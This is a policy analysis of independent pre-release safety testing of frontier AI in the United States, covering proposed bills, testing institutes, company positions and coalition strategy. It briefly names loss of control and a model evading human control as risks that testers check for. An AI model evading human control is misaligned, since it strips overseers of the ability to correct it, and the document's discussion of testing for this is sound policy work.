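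In independent testing before release, someone other than the developer checks a model for dangerous abilities while the developer can still withhold it. In the strict version, a government can stop the release.

| Condition | Does it hold in December 2026? | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A precise demand | Mostly | Three proposed laws, though without an agreed pass mark |
| A public sponsor | Partly | Members of Congress support a legal duty, but the White House does not |
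| A permanent body | Mostly | American and British institutes test models, by agreement with companies |
| Interests that do not oppose it | Partly | OpenAI and Anthropic are in favour, but Sacks objects to the costs |
| Pressure from outside | Yes | Polls, the employees' letter and a series of incidents |

By June, Amodei was asking for outside tests in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and AI that automates AI research. The Decoder reported that he based the proposal on the American aviation regulator, which inspects aircraft designs before they fly. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) described three proposals before Congress in early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing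 an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three.

AI safety testing still lacks a standard for passing. Miotti objected in 2023 that testers can find only the dangers on their list and that nobody has a complete list. Since a clean result therefore doesn't prove that a model is safe, he would require the developer to prove it. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) explains that companies resist fixed limits because ambiguity gives them more room to bargain with regulators. It also cites experiments modelled on climate change, in which players stopped cooperating when they didn't know where the catastrophic threshold lay. Governments promised at Seoul to define such thresholds for AI, but companies still set their own.

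**A public sponsor.** Most of the bills' named sponsors are Democrats, and any bill would need the president's signature or enough votes in Congress to override his veto. Bills that haven't passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will expire and have to be reintroduced. But the White House has moved closer to the demand. Its AI task force told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, and Hashim and colleagues think Schiff's licensing scheme would in effect formalise what the administration already does. If they are right, the administration is now in effect licensing developers despite the order's ban on licensing.

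The US AI Safety Institute continued after the change of president under a new name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It tests models before release under voluntary agreements with major developers, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). The firm lists the center's focus as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, but not loss of control. Neither the center nor its British counterpart can compel a company to hand over a model.

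Mengesha argues that a standing body is also useful when testing fails. In nuclear safety, for example, the International Atomic Energy Agency maintains a common scale for classifying accidents, so governments don't have to argue about terms during an accident. He proposes that AI companies, cloud providers and agencies file plans for what each would do in a given emergency.

Companies usually have more reason to fight safety measures than the public has to support them, since a few companies bear most of the cost and everybody gets a little of the benefit. Independent audits are unusual because some of those companies are asking for them. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reported that OpenAI endorsed such a requirement in September. A binding rule would cost the leading laboratories something, but they would no longer have to worry that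 a rival was skipping the tests. Miotti can still expect the companies to fight a cap like his, because it would take away the product itself.

**Pressure from outside** is the condition that holds most clearly, and the one elite forums contribute to least. It is also the least stable, because a year without incidents could weaken it.

### Agreement without shared reasons

Outside pressure would be stronger if people who worry about present harms and people who worry about extreme risks asked for the same things. In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) proposed that they do so through an "incompletely theorized agreement", a term from constitutional law for agreeing on a practical measure while leaving deeper disagreements unresolved. Such agreements suit urgent problems where the underlying dispute is unlikely to be settled soon. For instance, governments adopted the Universal Declaration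 of Human Rights without first agreeing on where rights come from.

Stix and Maas feared that policymakers would treat a divided field as a set of interest groups. They contrasted nanotechnology, where a public quarrel between two scientists in 2003 came to define the field, with missile defence. In the 1950s and 1960s, scientists who opposed anti-missile systems agreed on concrete goals and built links with officials and with Soviet colleagues, which helped prepare the way for the 1972 treaty limiting such systems.

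For AI, they suggested cooperation on military uses, disinformation, manipulation and the publication of research that others could misuse. Groups with different concerns could also cooperate on independent testing. One group wants an outsider to check whether a model discriminates against job applicants, and another wants to know whether it evades human control. Both need a law that gives outsiders access to the model, and both benefit if the results are public.

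Stix and Maas acknowledged three weaknesses in this kind of agreement. It can break down without warning because the partners never worked out its limits. If a regulator could afford only half of the tests, for example, the partners would soon be arguing about which half to run. A hasty agreement can also cut short a debate that would have led to a better policy. And the partners may settle on a phrase such as "responsible AI", which everyone can support because it is too vague to enforce. Stix and Maas considered this the worst outcome, since it hides the disagreement and changes nothing. They advised tying any agreement to a specific policy.

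The White House accord also shows that one partner may get everything. Its first layer covers alignment and cyber, biological and chemical threats but, according to Mascellino's description, doesn't mention discrimination or jobs. A civil rights group that had campaigned for outside audits would have got audits that covered other groups' concerns rather than its own.

State laws may be a better subject for an agreement. Campaigners against discrimination want to keep them because states regulate how employers and landlords use AI, and so do campaigners concerned about catastrophic risks, because California and New York already require frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks, as Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* notes. The Senate draft in September would have overridden state AI laws, but none of the three proposals that Hashim and colleagues described in December would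 override stronger state laws.
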